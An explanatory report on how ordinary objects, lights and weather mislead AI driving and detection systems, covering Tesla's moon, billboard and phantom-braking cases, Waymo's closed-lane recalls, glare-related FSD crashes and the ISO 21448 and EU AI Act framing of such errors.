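# Ordinary objects and scenes that mislead deployed AI systems without an attacker

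## What does it mean for an ordinary object to mislead an AI system?

AI systems that interpret camera images, sound or text sometimes misread ordinary things that nobody put there to fool them. A driver-assistance system mistook a low moon for a traffic light. A weapon-detection system mistook a snack bag for a gun. A search engine's AI summary repeated a joke from a web page as advice.

A benign artefact is an ordinary object, marking, light, sound or piece of text that misleads an AI system although nobody meant it to. "Benign" refers only to the intent, and the outcome can still be harmful, as when a false report of a gun brings armed police. A misperception is the system's wrong reading of what is in front of it. It can be a false alarm, where the system reports something that is not there, or a miss, where it fails to report something that is.

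### From pixels to action

A camera delivers a stream of frames, each a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness at every point. A detector, usually a neural network trained on many labelled pictures, marks the regions of each frame that seem to contain an object (detection) and gives each region a label from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian or traffic light. The fixed list explains some misperceptions, because a detector with no label for the moon can only ignore the bright disc or label it as something else.

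The detector gives each label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. People often read the score as a probability, though it may not match how often the model is right. The system discards findings that score below a threshold its makers or operators have chosen. It passes the rest to software that responds, for example by showing an alert on a guard's screen or by steering and braking a car.

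Later stages of an AI system may not have access to the image. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a driving system whose path planner receives a list of nearby objects every 50 milliseconds, with each object's class, position, speed and heading. The planner has no image to check the list against, so if a road sign is listed as a vehicle, the planner will brake as it would for a vehicle.

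To see what the threshold does, suppose a weapon detector scans footage from a transit network's cameras. In one year, 20 people carry a visible gun past the cameras, and 10,000 carry something dark and roughly gun-sized, such as a phone, a folded umbrella or a cordless drill.

| Threshold | Guns reported | Guns missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 1 | 300 | 6% |
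| 0.80 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 cuts false alarms from 300 to 2 but raises misses from 1 to 10. Even at the lowest setting, the detector rejects 97% of the harmless objects, but about sixteen in seventeen alarms are false because guns are so much rarer than umbrellas. Changing the threshold also can't correct a wrong ranking. If an umbrella scores 0.90 and a half-hidden pistol scores 0.70, any threshold low enough to flag the pistol also flags the umbrella. To separate them, the operator needs a better detector or more evidence, such as a second camera angle or a person who checks the picture before anyone acts.

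An error in a single frame seldom determines whether a moving car brakes in time. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, which extends the car industry's method for analysing such errors, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out that one missed frame may cause a momentary lack of braking, which the car can make up for by braking harder afterwards. A miss that persists while the car closes on an obstacle leaves no room for this correction. They therefore propose describing dangerous errors as patterns over time, for instance by the total duration of missed detection during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. Benign artefacts such as a printed sign or a low moon can produce the same error repeatedly because they stay in view, whereas random sensor noise changes from frame to frame and tends to cancel out.

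### The causal chain in ISO 21448

Car engineers have the most exact vocabulary for errors of this kind. It is set out in the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system that is working as built.

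The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), contains an example that is a benign artefact in all but name. On a highway, a car's automated emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes. In the terms of the 2022 edition, the event unfolds like this:

1. The sign, seen from that angle and distance, is the triggering condition. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the standard's definition: a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour.
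2. The sign activates a functional insufficiency, here a detector that cannot reliably tell a metal sign from the back of a car.
3. The wrong entry in the object list leads to hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle: the car slows on its own with nothing in its way, which drivers call phantom braking.
4. Harm follows only if the surroundings allow it. With an empty road behind, the passengers get a jolt. With a lorry close behind, a collision is possible, and the lorry driver may still prevent it by braking in time.

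The insufficiency in step 2 can be in the specification or in the performance. For example, developers may specify a detection range too short for the roads the car will use. Or the specification may be sound, but the detector misses too many obstacles. Both examples come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima.

Nothing in the four steps has broken. The camera took a sharp picture, the processor computed correctly, and the brakes responded to the command. ISO 26262, a separate and older family of standards, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, describe this as "looking inwards", at components that malfunction. SOTIF also requires engineers to look outwards, at conditions the sensors cannot handle; their examples are radar "ghosts" and direct sunlight that blinds a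 camera. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a vehicle that fully satisfies ISO 26262 can still cause accidents.

A detector that confuses signs with cars could be called a defective product, and ISO partly accepts this view in the introduction to ISO 21448, which says that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. ISO keeps the two apart for a practical reason. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it, so its methods are of little help when the function is dangerous even when carried out as intended. A workshop can replace a failed chip, but to address the detector's confusion, developers have to modify the system, restrict where the function operates, or hand control back to the driver, all of which ISO 21448 lists among its measures. The distinction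 helps engineers find a remedy but does not excuse bad design.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* shows that the definitions are circular. Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions are used to explain hazardous behaviour, but both are defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. As a result, a weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only once somebody has linked it to danger. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard uses the term "potential functional insufficiency" for weaknesses whose ability to cause hazardous behaviour is not yet established. If a car misperceives the moon as a traffic light and shows it on its display, but drives on at the same speed, its weakness would fall under that term.

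The chain applies to misses too, although the trigger is less obvious when the system reports nothing. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the triggering condition for a miss includes the missed object itself and whatever helped to hide it from the detector, such as bad weather or the object's own unusual appearance. An overturned lorry that shows its roof to oncoming traffic could be a trigger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also separate the features of a scene that affect the sensors from those that affect the danger. The presence of an obstacle affects both, while its colour affects only the camera image and the grip of the road surface affects only the danger. A harmless-looking detail such as colour can therefore determine whether a car detects something it must not hit, but engineers have to establish whether it contributed to a particular miss. ISO 21448 requires them to search for triggers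 before release.

### Neighbouring cases

Intent separates an attack from a benign artefact. A person who sticks printed patches on a stop sign so that a detector will read it as a speed-limit sign has made an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. A peeling sticker on the same sign can mislead the detector without anyone intending it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a method for building safety arguments about autonomous systems, likewise divides lack of robustness into malicious attacks and natural variations such as sensor noise. For a track detector, it allows developers to argue that resistance to attacks is not relevant to the intended use, if a team of experts approves. That argument may be sound where attackers are unlikely, but it does not cover accidental causes such as peeling stickers. Drivers can also deceive their own cars, for instance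 by using a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. ISO's draft calls this feature abuse and leaves it out of scope.

A hardware fault can produce the same output as a benign artefact. A failing image sensor might put a dark vertical streak in every frame, and the detector might label the streak a pole. There is no pole in the scene, and replacing the camera would fix the problem. However, equipment can also cause errors without being faulty. ISO treats the optical properties of the windscreen, and vibration caused by a sensor's position, as matters for ISO 21448 because the glass and bracket may both be exactly as the designers intended.

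In a staged test, someone arranges the scene to provoke an error. For example, an engineer might drive a car past a van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors to see whether the car brakes. The van is ordinary enough, but the engineer put it there, so the result is not an accident from daily traffic. The engineer can isolate the cause by removing the photograph and driving past again, but the test cannot show how often cars meet such vans.

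Some failures involve no misreading. ISO's draft gives the example of a driving function that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The rule for following that vehicle was inadequate, even though the system may have detected it and measured its distance correctly. Conrad and Schildbach isolate weaknesses in planning by assuming that the planner receives map data that is always accurate and a complete list of the relevant moving objects. ISO 21448 covers both planning failures like these and misperceptions, so SOTIF is a wider category than errors about ordinary objects.

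Advertisers intend to influence people, so we need to specify when an advertisement counts as a benign artefact. A poster that persuades a passing driver to buy a hamburger does not count if the car's detector ignores it or labels it correctly, because the detector has not misperceived anything. If the poster shows a stop sign and a car stops for it, the poster is a benign artefact, since the advertiser meant to influence customers, not cars. The same applies to sales copy on a web page. Text that an attacker plants so that an AI system will treat it as an instruction is prompt injection, which is an attack.

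### The distinction in the EU AI Act

European law makes a similar distinction. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In the original wording of July 2024, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It says technical solutions must, where appropriate, address threats including adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

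The words "attempts" and "designed" exclude benign artefacts from paragraph 5. An advertiser whose poster stops a car is a third party who has changed the system's behaviour, but without attempting to. Paragraph 4 fits the case better, though only loosely, because the poster is not an error, fault or inconsistency in the street. The error arises when the system interprets it. *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's preamble, fits more closely because it includes "unexpected situations" among the limitations that high-risk systems should withstand. Paragraph 4 also covers internal faults, so it places the failed chip and the misleading poster under one duty, although the car industry assigns them to different standards.

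These requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Once Article 15's requirements apply, intent may be hard to establish from the system's own records. A stop sign with a few stickers on it produces the same camera image whether a bored teenager or a saboteur put them there, so the detector outputs the same label and score. To determine which paragraph of the article is at issue, an investigator has to find out who applied the stickers and why.

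## Which signs, lights and shadows have cars taken for something else?

The best-known cases on roads come from Tesla owners who filmed their own cars in 2020 and 2021. In April 2020 Tesla began releasing Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a feature still in testing that slows and stops the car at traffic lights and stop signs. It works with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and holds a set speed while the driver supervises. Levin notes in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that owners had to switch the feature on. When it is on, the car can brake for something it mistakes for a traffic light or stop sign.

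A Tesla's central screen shows the objects its software has detected, so an owner can film a phantom traffic light on the screen and then the road, where there is none. Such a video is good evidence of how the software labelled the scene but weaker evidence of why the car braked, because it seldom shows whether the driver's foot was on a pedal and never shows the detector's confidence score.

### The moon, the sun and a flag

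In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of the car's screen showing one yellow traffic light after another on a highway that had none. The car had mistaken a low, unusually yellow moon for the lights. The owner told Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", according to the post preserved in *Incident 145* of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. But Robitzki's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light* says the car in the video held a steady 64 mph and drove through every imaginary light. The accounts could both be right if the owner was pressing the accelerator, though this can't be confirmed from the video. If the car would have held its speed unaided, the moon exposed only a potential functional insufficiency.

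Mistaking the sun for a traffic light had a clearer effect on speed. In *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, a thread on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, a driver describes heading towards the setting sun on a freeway at 65 mph in a car running software version 2020.36.3.1. Smoke from fires in southern California had turned the sun into a small red disc just above the horizon, straight ahead of the lane and at about the height of a traffic light. The screen showed a red light several times, and the car slowed gradually, as it did when approaching a real one. The driver posted a photograph taken while Autopilot was still engaged, but the only evidence for the slowing is the driver's account.

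The driver also estimated that the sun looked as large as a traffic light 100 feet away, which is about right. Seen from Earth, the sun and the moon are each about half a degree across, as is the 12-inch lens of a standard American traffic light from about 108 feet. Their size in a single image therefore cannot distinguish them, and smoke or a low position in the sky can give the sun or moon a colour like a traffic light's.

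Movement can distinguish a real traffic light from the sun or moon. At 65 mph, a car passes under a light 108 feet ahead in just over a second, and the light doubles in apparent width in about half that time. The sun and moon stay the same size. The series of separate lights in the moon video suggests that the software kept placing a new light at a plausible distance instead of linking the detections to one object that never came closer.

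A second owner in the forum thread reported a related error in Seattle. While the car was waiting at traffic lights facing the sun, its screen showed the sun as an extra light that switched between yellow and red. The extra light vanished when the car moved off. The owner guessed that the real lights on either side had made the software more likely to label the sun as a traffic light. That may explain the Seattle error, but the freeway driver's car made its error while moving, with no intersection in sight.

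A flag gives better evidence of what caused the error than the sun or the moon, because the car's display changed as the flag moved. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) describes a video taken from a Model 3 in front of a service station. The screen showed traffic lights that changed from red to yellow and back. The owner then turned the camera to two upright flags with the word "coop" in red and orange letters. As the flags waved, the colour on the screen changed with the round letters facing the car. The error did no harm because the car was parked.

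### A billboard, a restaurant sign and a lorry

The clearest case of a harmless object making a car stop is a billboard. In April 2021 Andy Weedman, a Tesla Model 3 owner, wrote that his car "kept slamming on the brakes" at a place with no stop sign, and that he noticed the billboard only after several drives. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* shows the billboard, which reminds drivers to stop for school buses and pictures a stop sign next to a giant police officer. Weedman returned to film the car, and according to Futurism, a technology news site, it went from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road with Autopilot engaged.

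This is stronger evidence than the moon video because the car made the error repeatedly at one spot, the object is identifiable, and the video shows the whole sequence from the sign to the car stopping. Even without a staged test, it is hard to think of another reason the car would stop beside a large picture of a stop sign.

Tesla could train its software to ignore stop signs on billboards, but Jalopnik's writer points out that a real stop sign can stand in front of a billboard and, from the car's position, seem to be part of it. The software might then ignore the real sign. For the driver, an unneeded stop on a quiet road is usually less dangerous than driving through a real stop sign. The writer also reports once fooling a Mazda's sign-recognition system with markers and a misspelled sign. The trick was deliberate, but it shows that another maker's system could also accept a sign that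 few people would.

The Burger King case is older and less well documented. Soon after Tesla launched the feature in April 2020, an owner posted a video of a car mistaking a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. Levin reports that the car began to slow on a 40 mph road, then carried on. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the car slowed and stopped. Levin's account deserves more weight because it describes this particular video, while the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

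Burger King used the error in an advertisement that June, offering a free burger to people who posted pictures of their cars making the same mistake. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* found that several Tesla owners used the campaign's hashtags, but none reproduced the error. This is weak evidence that the error was rare, because the promotion lasted a day, few owners may have tried seriously, and Tesla could have changed the software in the meantime. It does suggest that not every Burger King sign would stop every Tesla.

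In June 2021 the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a video of the car's screen at about 80 mph. On the screen, traffic lights stream out of the back of the lorry ahead and fly over the car, which Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* compares to a video game. A second clip showed three traffic lights on the back of the lorry, so the detector's label was correct. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* explains that the lights were switched off and being transported. The car showed no sign of braking hard for them.

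The software had correctly detected traffic lights but treated cargo as signals fixed above the road. The display fits that explanation, because software that treats every traffic light as stationary will place one on the road ahead, show the car driving under it, then detect the same light still on the lorry and place another. More training pictures of traffic lights would not necessarily help, because a light on a lorry can look the same as one at a junction. The software needs to use the lights' motion or their position on the back of a vehicle.

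Tangermann, in *Tesla Mistakes Horse and Buggy for Murderous Semi Truck*, describes a video filmed near Zurich in which a Tesla's screen showed a horse-drawn carriage as several wrong things in turn, including a van followed by a pedestrian and an articulated lorry driving backwards. A detector could behave this way if its fixed list of labels had no entry for a carriage and several other entries scored about equally well. However, the video shows only what the screen displayed, so it doesn't establish which labels were on the list.

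### Phantom braking and the US investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into phantom braking (PE22002) on 16 February 2022 and gathered thousands of reports. The investigation covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), defines the alleged defect as an unexpected slowing that the driver did not request while Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) is engaged. FSD is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance package, and it too needs a driver's supervision.

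NHTSA distinguishes the slowing in PE22002 from false activation of automated emergency braking. Emergency braking monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on, and sounds and displays a collision warning when it intervenes. The slowing did not occur when the driver-assistance functions were switched off.

The complaints began to rise in November 2021. NHTSA had 99 by the end of that year and 314 by the day it opened the investigation. The final count was 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or about 25,900 in total after NHTSA removed duplicates. These probably involve fewer than 25,900 cars, because the same table separately lists 3,547 as the "count of unique VINs" (vehicle identification numbers).

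Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is moderate braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, while losing 20 mph in one second would take about 9, close to the limit of the tyres' grip on a dry road. Drivers reported no vehicle ahead in their lane, and they typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowing. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, so Weedman's car, which stopped at the billboard, was not typical.

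Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road, but NHTSA did not conclude that shadows caused the braking. A shadow is a plausible trigger because it has a sharp edge, can lie right across a lane, and appears in a camera image much as a dark object does. However, sunny highways with shadows are common, and drivers often use cruise control on them, so many complaints would come from such roads even if shadows had no effect. To isolate their effect, NHTSA would have to compare how often cars braked per mile with and without shadows.

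In mid-2021 Tesla moved from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found in its closing document that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" this change. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio wave. A shadow gives no echo, so radar can provide evidence against a camera's false report of an obstacle there, and a system without radar lacks that check. However, radar also produces false echoes, and the timing does not prove that removing it caused the behaviour. Publicity also influenced the number of complaints, which coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

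Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed parts of the programming behind unexpected slowing. Reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but some of the fall could also be due to fading publicity, or to owners getting used to the slowing and no longer reporting it. The counts alone can't show how much each contributed.

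NHTSA identified no collisions, injuries or deaths and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla. It cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", no sideways movement, and no loss of distance to the following vehicle large enough to cause a collision. A rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on how closely that vehicle follows. If a car loses 20 mph evenly over two seconds and the driver behind takes a second and a half to react, the gap shrinks by about 5 metres before that driver responds. At 70 mph, the often recommended two-second gap is over 60 metres, but a lorry following at 10 metres would have lost half its margin and still be closing at 15 mph.

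According to the document, closing the investigation does not mean that NHTSA ruled out a safety-related defect, and the agency reserved the right to act again. It had made only a preliminary evaluation. The lack of collisions is reassuring about how the cars had behaved in the traffic they encountered, but it does not explain what their software had mistaken for a reason to brake.

### Tesla's newer software

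Tesla's software has changed greatly since the moon video, and public evidence doesn't show whether the current version would make the same mistake. More recent complaints involve real traffic lights. In a separate investigation opened in 2025, NHTSA counted 18 complaints and one media report alleging that a Tesla using FSD had failed to stay stopped at a red light, stop fully, or correctly detect and display the signal's state. It also had six reports of cars that entered a junction against a red light and then crashed. Only the failure to detect the signal's state is clearly a misperception, and the rest may have been bad decisions.

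Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety data on FSD in Europe, reports over 230,000 scenario tests in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. Each test was an encounter with a predefined part of the road, such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary signals but weak evidence about a low moon or a lorry carrying lights, because these would appear in a test only by chance.

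Drivers continue to report individual cases of odd behaviour, but the causes are often unclear. In August 2026 a car using FSD version 14.3.6 was travelling at 110 km/h on a Quebec highway when it tried to take an exit it had already passed. The driver took over before the car left the road. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch* describes a dry road with fresh markings and no other traffic. The car could have misread the lane, relied on a wrong position on its map, or planned a bad route from correct information. Dashcam video is not enough to tell which of these happened.

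### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo robotaxis, which carry no driver who can override them, repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for construction. The cars drove past the signs and cones meant to warn traffic, so any misperception was a failure to detect something that was there. That kind of error leaves no phantom object on a screen for someone to film, and outsiders depend largely on the company's own account of the cause.

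That account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and updated in July. The recall covered 3,871 cars that could travel on freeways without a driver. The available explanations for the later events come from news reports of a second recall, in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the counts from the recall documents, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) gives the company's explanation.

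| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 cars | Wrong priority for avoiding other hazards, "and/or" failure to recognise the construction zone |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | "Unusual circumstances" |
| 9 November | 3 | "Unusual circumstances" |

By Waymo's account, the April events were failures of perception. The cars "did not recognize and drove past" the signs and entered planned construction zones. The report does not identify what made the signs hard to recognise.

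The cause is less certain in May, when seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A car's planning failed if it recognised the closure but gave priority to avoiding some other hazard, whereas its perception failed if it did not recognise the construction zone. Waymo's "and/or" allows for either or both and does not specify which applied to each car. The failure could also lie between the two, if a car detected every cone correctly but did not recognise that a row of them closes a lane, much as the software in the lorry case identified the objects but misread their role.

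Waymo's remedy addressed both kinds of failure. The new software, which every car had by 29 June, recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a useful precaution because it does not require the car to be certain. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and to let remote staff help a car that entered one.

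In an earlier recall, Waymo was able to isolate a planning failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), the cars could slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. A better detector would not have solved the problem, because the cars had detected the flooding but responded inadequately.

Waymo's cars still had trouble with closures after the June remedy. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that, the next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department's spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard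 to Public Safety’*, that the repeated entries put construction workers at risk and had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The November recall covered 4,488 cars, and as of 30 November Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events. "Unusual circumstances" could describe a failure of perception, planning or both, so the recurrence does not show which part of the June remedy was inadequate.

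Waymo filed another recall at the same time, over police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal links it to a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. The car evidently read the signals correctly at first. In such cases, the software has to keep following an instruction after the officer is out of sight, which a detector that uses only the current image cannot do. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

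Before it lets the cars back on the freeways, the California department wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo will therefore have to show that perception and planning both work, whichever part failed in the autumn.

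## What happens when glare, snow, dust or rain hides what is there?

The cones that Waymo's cars drove past were visible, either in daylight or under street lamps. Glare, snow, dust and rain cause a different kind of miss because they remove or blur the evidence before it reaches the detector. Like billboards, they are benign artefacts, and every driver encounters them.

Missing an object is more dangerous when the system also fails to detect that its view has deteriorated, because it then continues at the same speed without warning. This second failure is easy to overlook because an empty object list can mean either that the road is clear or that snow covers the camera. The planner can distinguish the two only if other software checks image quality and reports it separately.

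### How light and weather remove evidence

Each pixel on a camera's sensor collects light during an exposure and can register only up to a maximum, which many image formats store as 255. Without this limit, a pale lorry might register 280 and the bright sky behind it 320. The camera records 255 for both, so the edge between them disappears and no later processing can restore it. Halving the exposure would lower the values to 140 and 160, but it would also lower a dark car in the shade from 12 to 6 and the road around it from 16 to 8, a difference that is hard to separate from the sensor's noise. Car cameras often combine several exposures to capture both bright and dark areas, though direct sun can exceed even their range.

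Sunlight also scatters off dust on the windscreen and reflects between the glass elements of a lens, which brightens the whole picture. If a car has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 60, an extra 150 raises them to 190 and 210. The difference is still 20, but that is now about a tenth of the road's brightness instead of a third. On a wet road at night, reflected headlights can hide the lane markings and create bright shapes where there is no lamp.

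In fog, smoke or airborne dust, contrast falls exponentially with distance: C = C₀e^(−βd), where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β depends on how thick the fog is. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and a car 150 metres away keeps about 1%. A driver at 65 mph who takes a second and a half to react needs roughly 100 metres to stop on a dry road, so the driver must start to respond when an obstacle has only 5% of its contrast.

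Snow or mud on the lens is so far out of focus that it appears as a smooth patch, with no edges for a detector to find. Moisture behind the camera's outer cover can have the same effect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes how cold or humid weather can cause condensation between the lens and outer cover of Tesla's cameras, and how the software sometimes fails to detect it.

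Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Raindrops and dust weaken the reflection from a real object, and they also reflect the pulse themselves, so the sensor reports a surface in empty air. Software can discard isolated points close to the sensor, but it may also discard a real wire or twig. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog and dust with little loss, but a radar signal that bounces off a guard rail can make a vehicle appear where there is none.

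### The white trailer in Florida

The first widely known death in a car using Autopilot happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S, which drove under the trailer without braking, killing the car's driver. Tesla wrote in a blog post that June that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Bad light is an easy explanation to accept for a crash, so it needs checking.

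The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave a different explanation in its 2017 report. It found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, so the car neither slowed nor sounded a warning. On that finding, the problem was a gap in the specification rather than the failure of performance Tesla had described, and the car might equally have hit a dark trailer under a grey sky.

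The car also had radar, which a bright sky does not affect. Musk wrote at the time that the radar tuned out anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. From the side, a high trailer can resemble such a sign on radar, so this filtering may have contributed to the miss.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car's driver, who had relied too heavily on the automation. It also found that both drivers had enough sight distance to prevent the crash. The sky may have reduced the trailer's contrast in the camera image, but an attentive person could have seen the trailer.

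### Full Self-Driving in glare and dust

The largest public investigation of misses in poor visibility concerns Tesla's FSD, which has relied on cameras alone since Tesla removed radar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A car using FSD in reduced visibility has a fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the software that detects degraded vision |
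| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of about 3.2 million cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September |

NHTSA began by examining four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026. One killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek, and another injured one person. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

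NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, defines the alleged defect as the failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, rather than the failure to see an obstacle. That focus is sensible because any camera loses sight of things in thick fog, and a supervised system can still be reasonably safe if it hands over in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". At 65 mph, the driver in the earlier calculation needs a warning at least three and a half seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle.

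Tesla's responses also led NHTSA to additional crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and these two failures need different remedies. When a tracked vehicle disappears from the object list although it had nowhere to go, that is a sign that something is wrong with the view, and software could respond by slowing the car. If the system never detected the vehicle, it must judge from the image alone whether the view is impaired.

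Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning could still have come too late. In its opening document for the engineering analysis (2026), NHTSA raises the concern that the updated system, like the original, fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately. The agency also added six recent incidents for analysis. In March it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so nobody outside Tesla could compare crashes before and after.

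The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. One possible difficulty is that if a car's software does not detect glare, its log may contain nothing to mark the crash as a glare crash. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns an NHTSA request for data on 22 reported incidents, so the agency had looked beyond the nine. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, NHTSA also told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. The fatal crash of November 2023 was reported to the agency seven months later.

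The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. People crash in fog and low sun too, and comparing FSD with them would require knowing how far FSD has driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but mileage by weather would be more useful.

#### Tesla's answer to glare

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said stops glare from degrading what its cameras capture. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That could help considerably, because ordinary processing compresses the brightest and darkest parts of an image and discards small differences there. But raw readings cannot reveal an edge between two pixels that have both reached the sensor's maximum, and they don't help with snow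 on a lens. In fog, they could preserve a faint contrast but not restore one that the fog has removed.

NHTSA has not accepted or rejected the claim. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars and software versions with the capability. Tesla must also assess, for each crash, whether the capability would have improved detection and the car's response. Those assessments would be more informative than the general claim, particularly for crashes that the other update would not have affected.

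#### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

The letter excludes conditions that a car's own equipment can handle, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. For the rest, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, and how long it then takes to alert the driver or hand over control. It also requests the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Together, these figures would show the speed at which a given fog leaves the driver too little time to react. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

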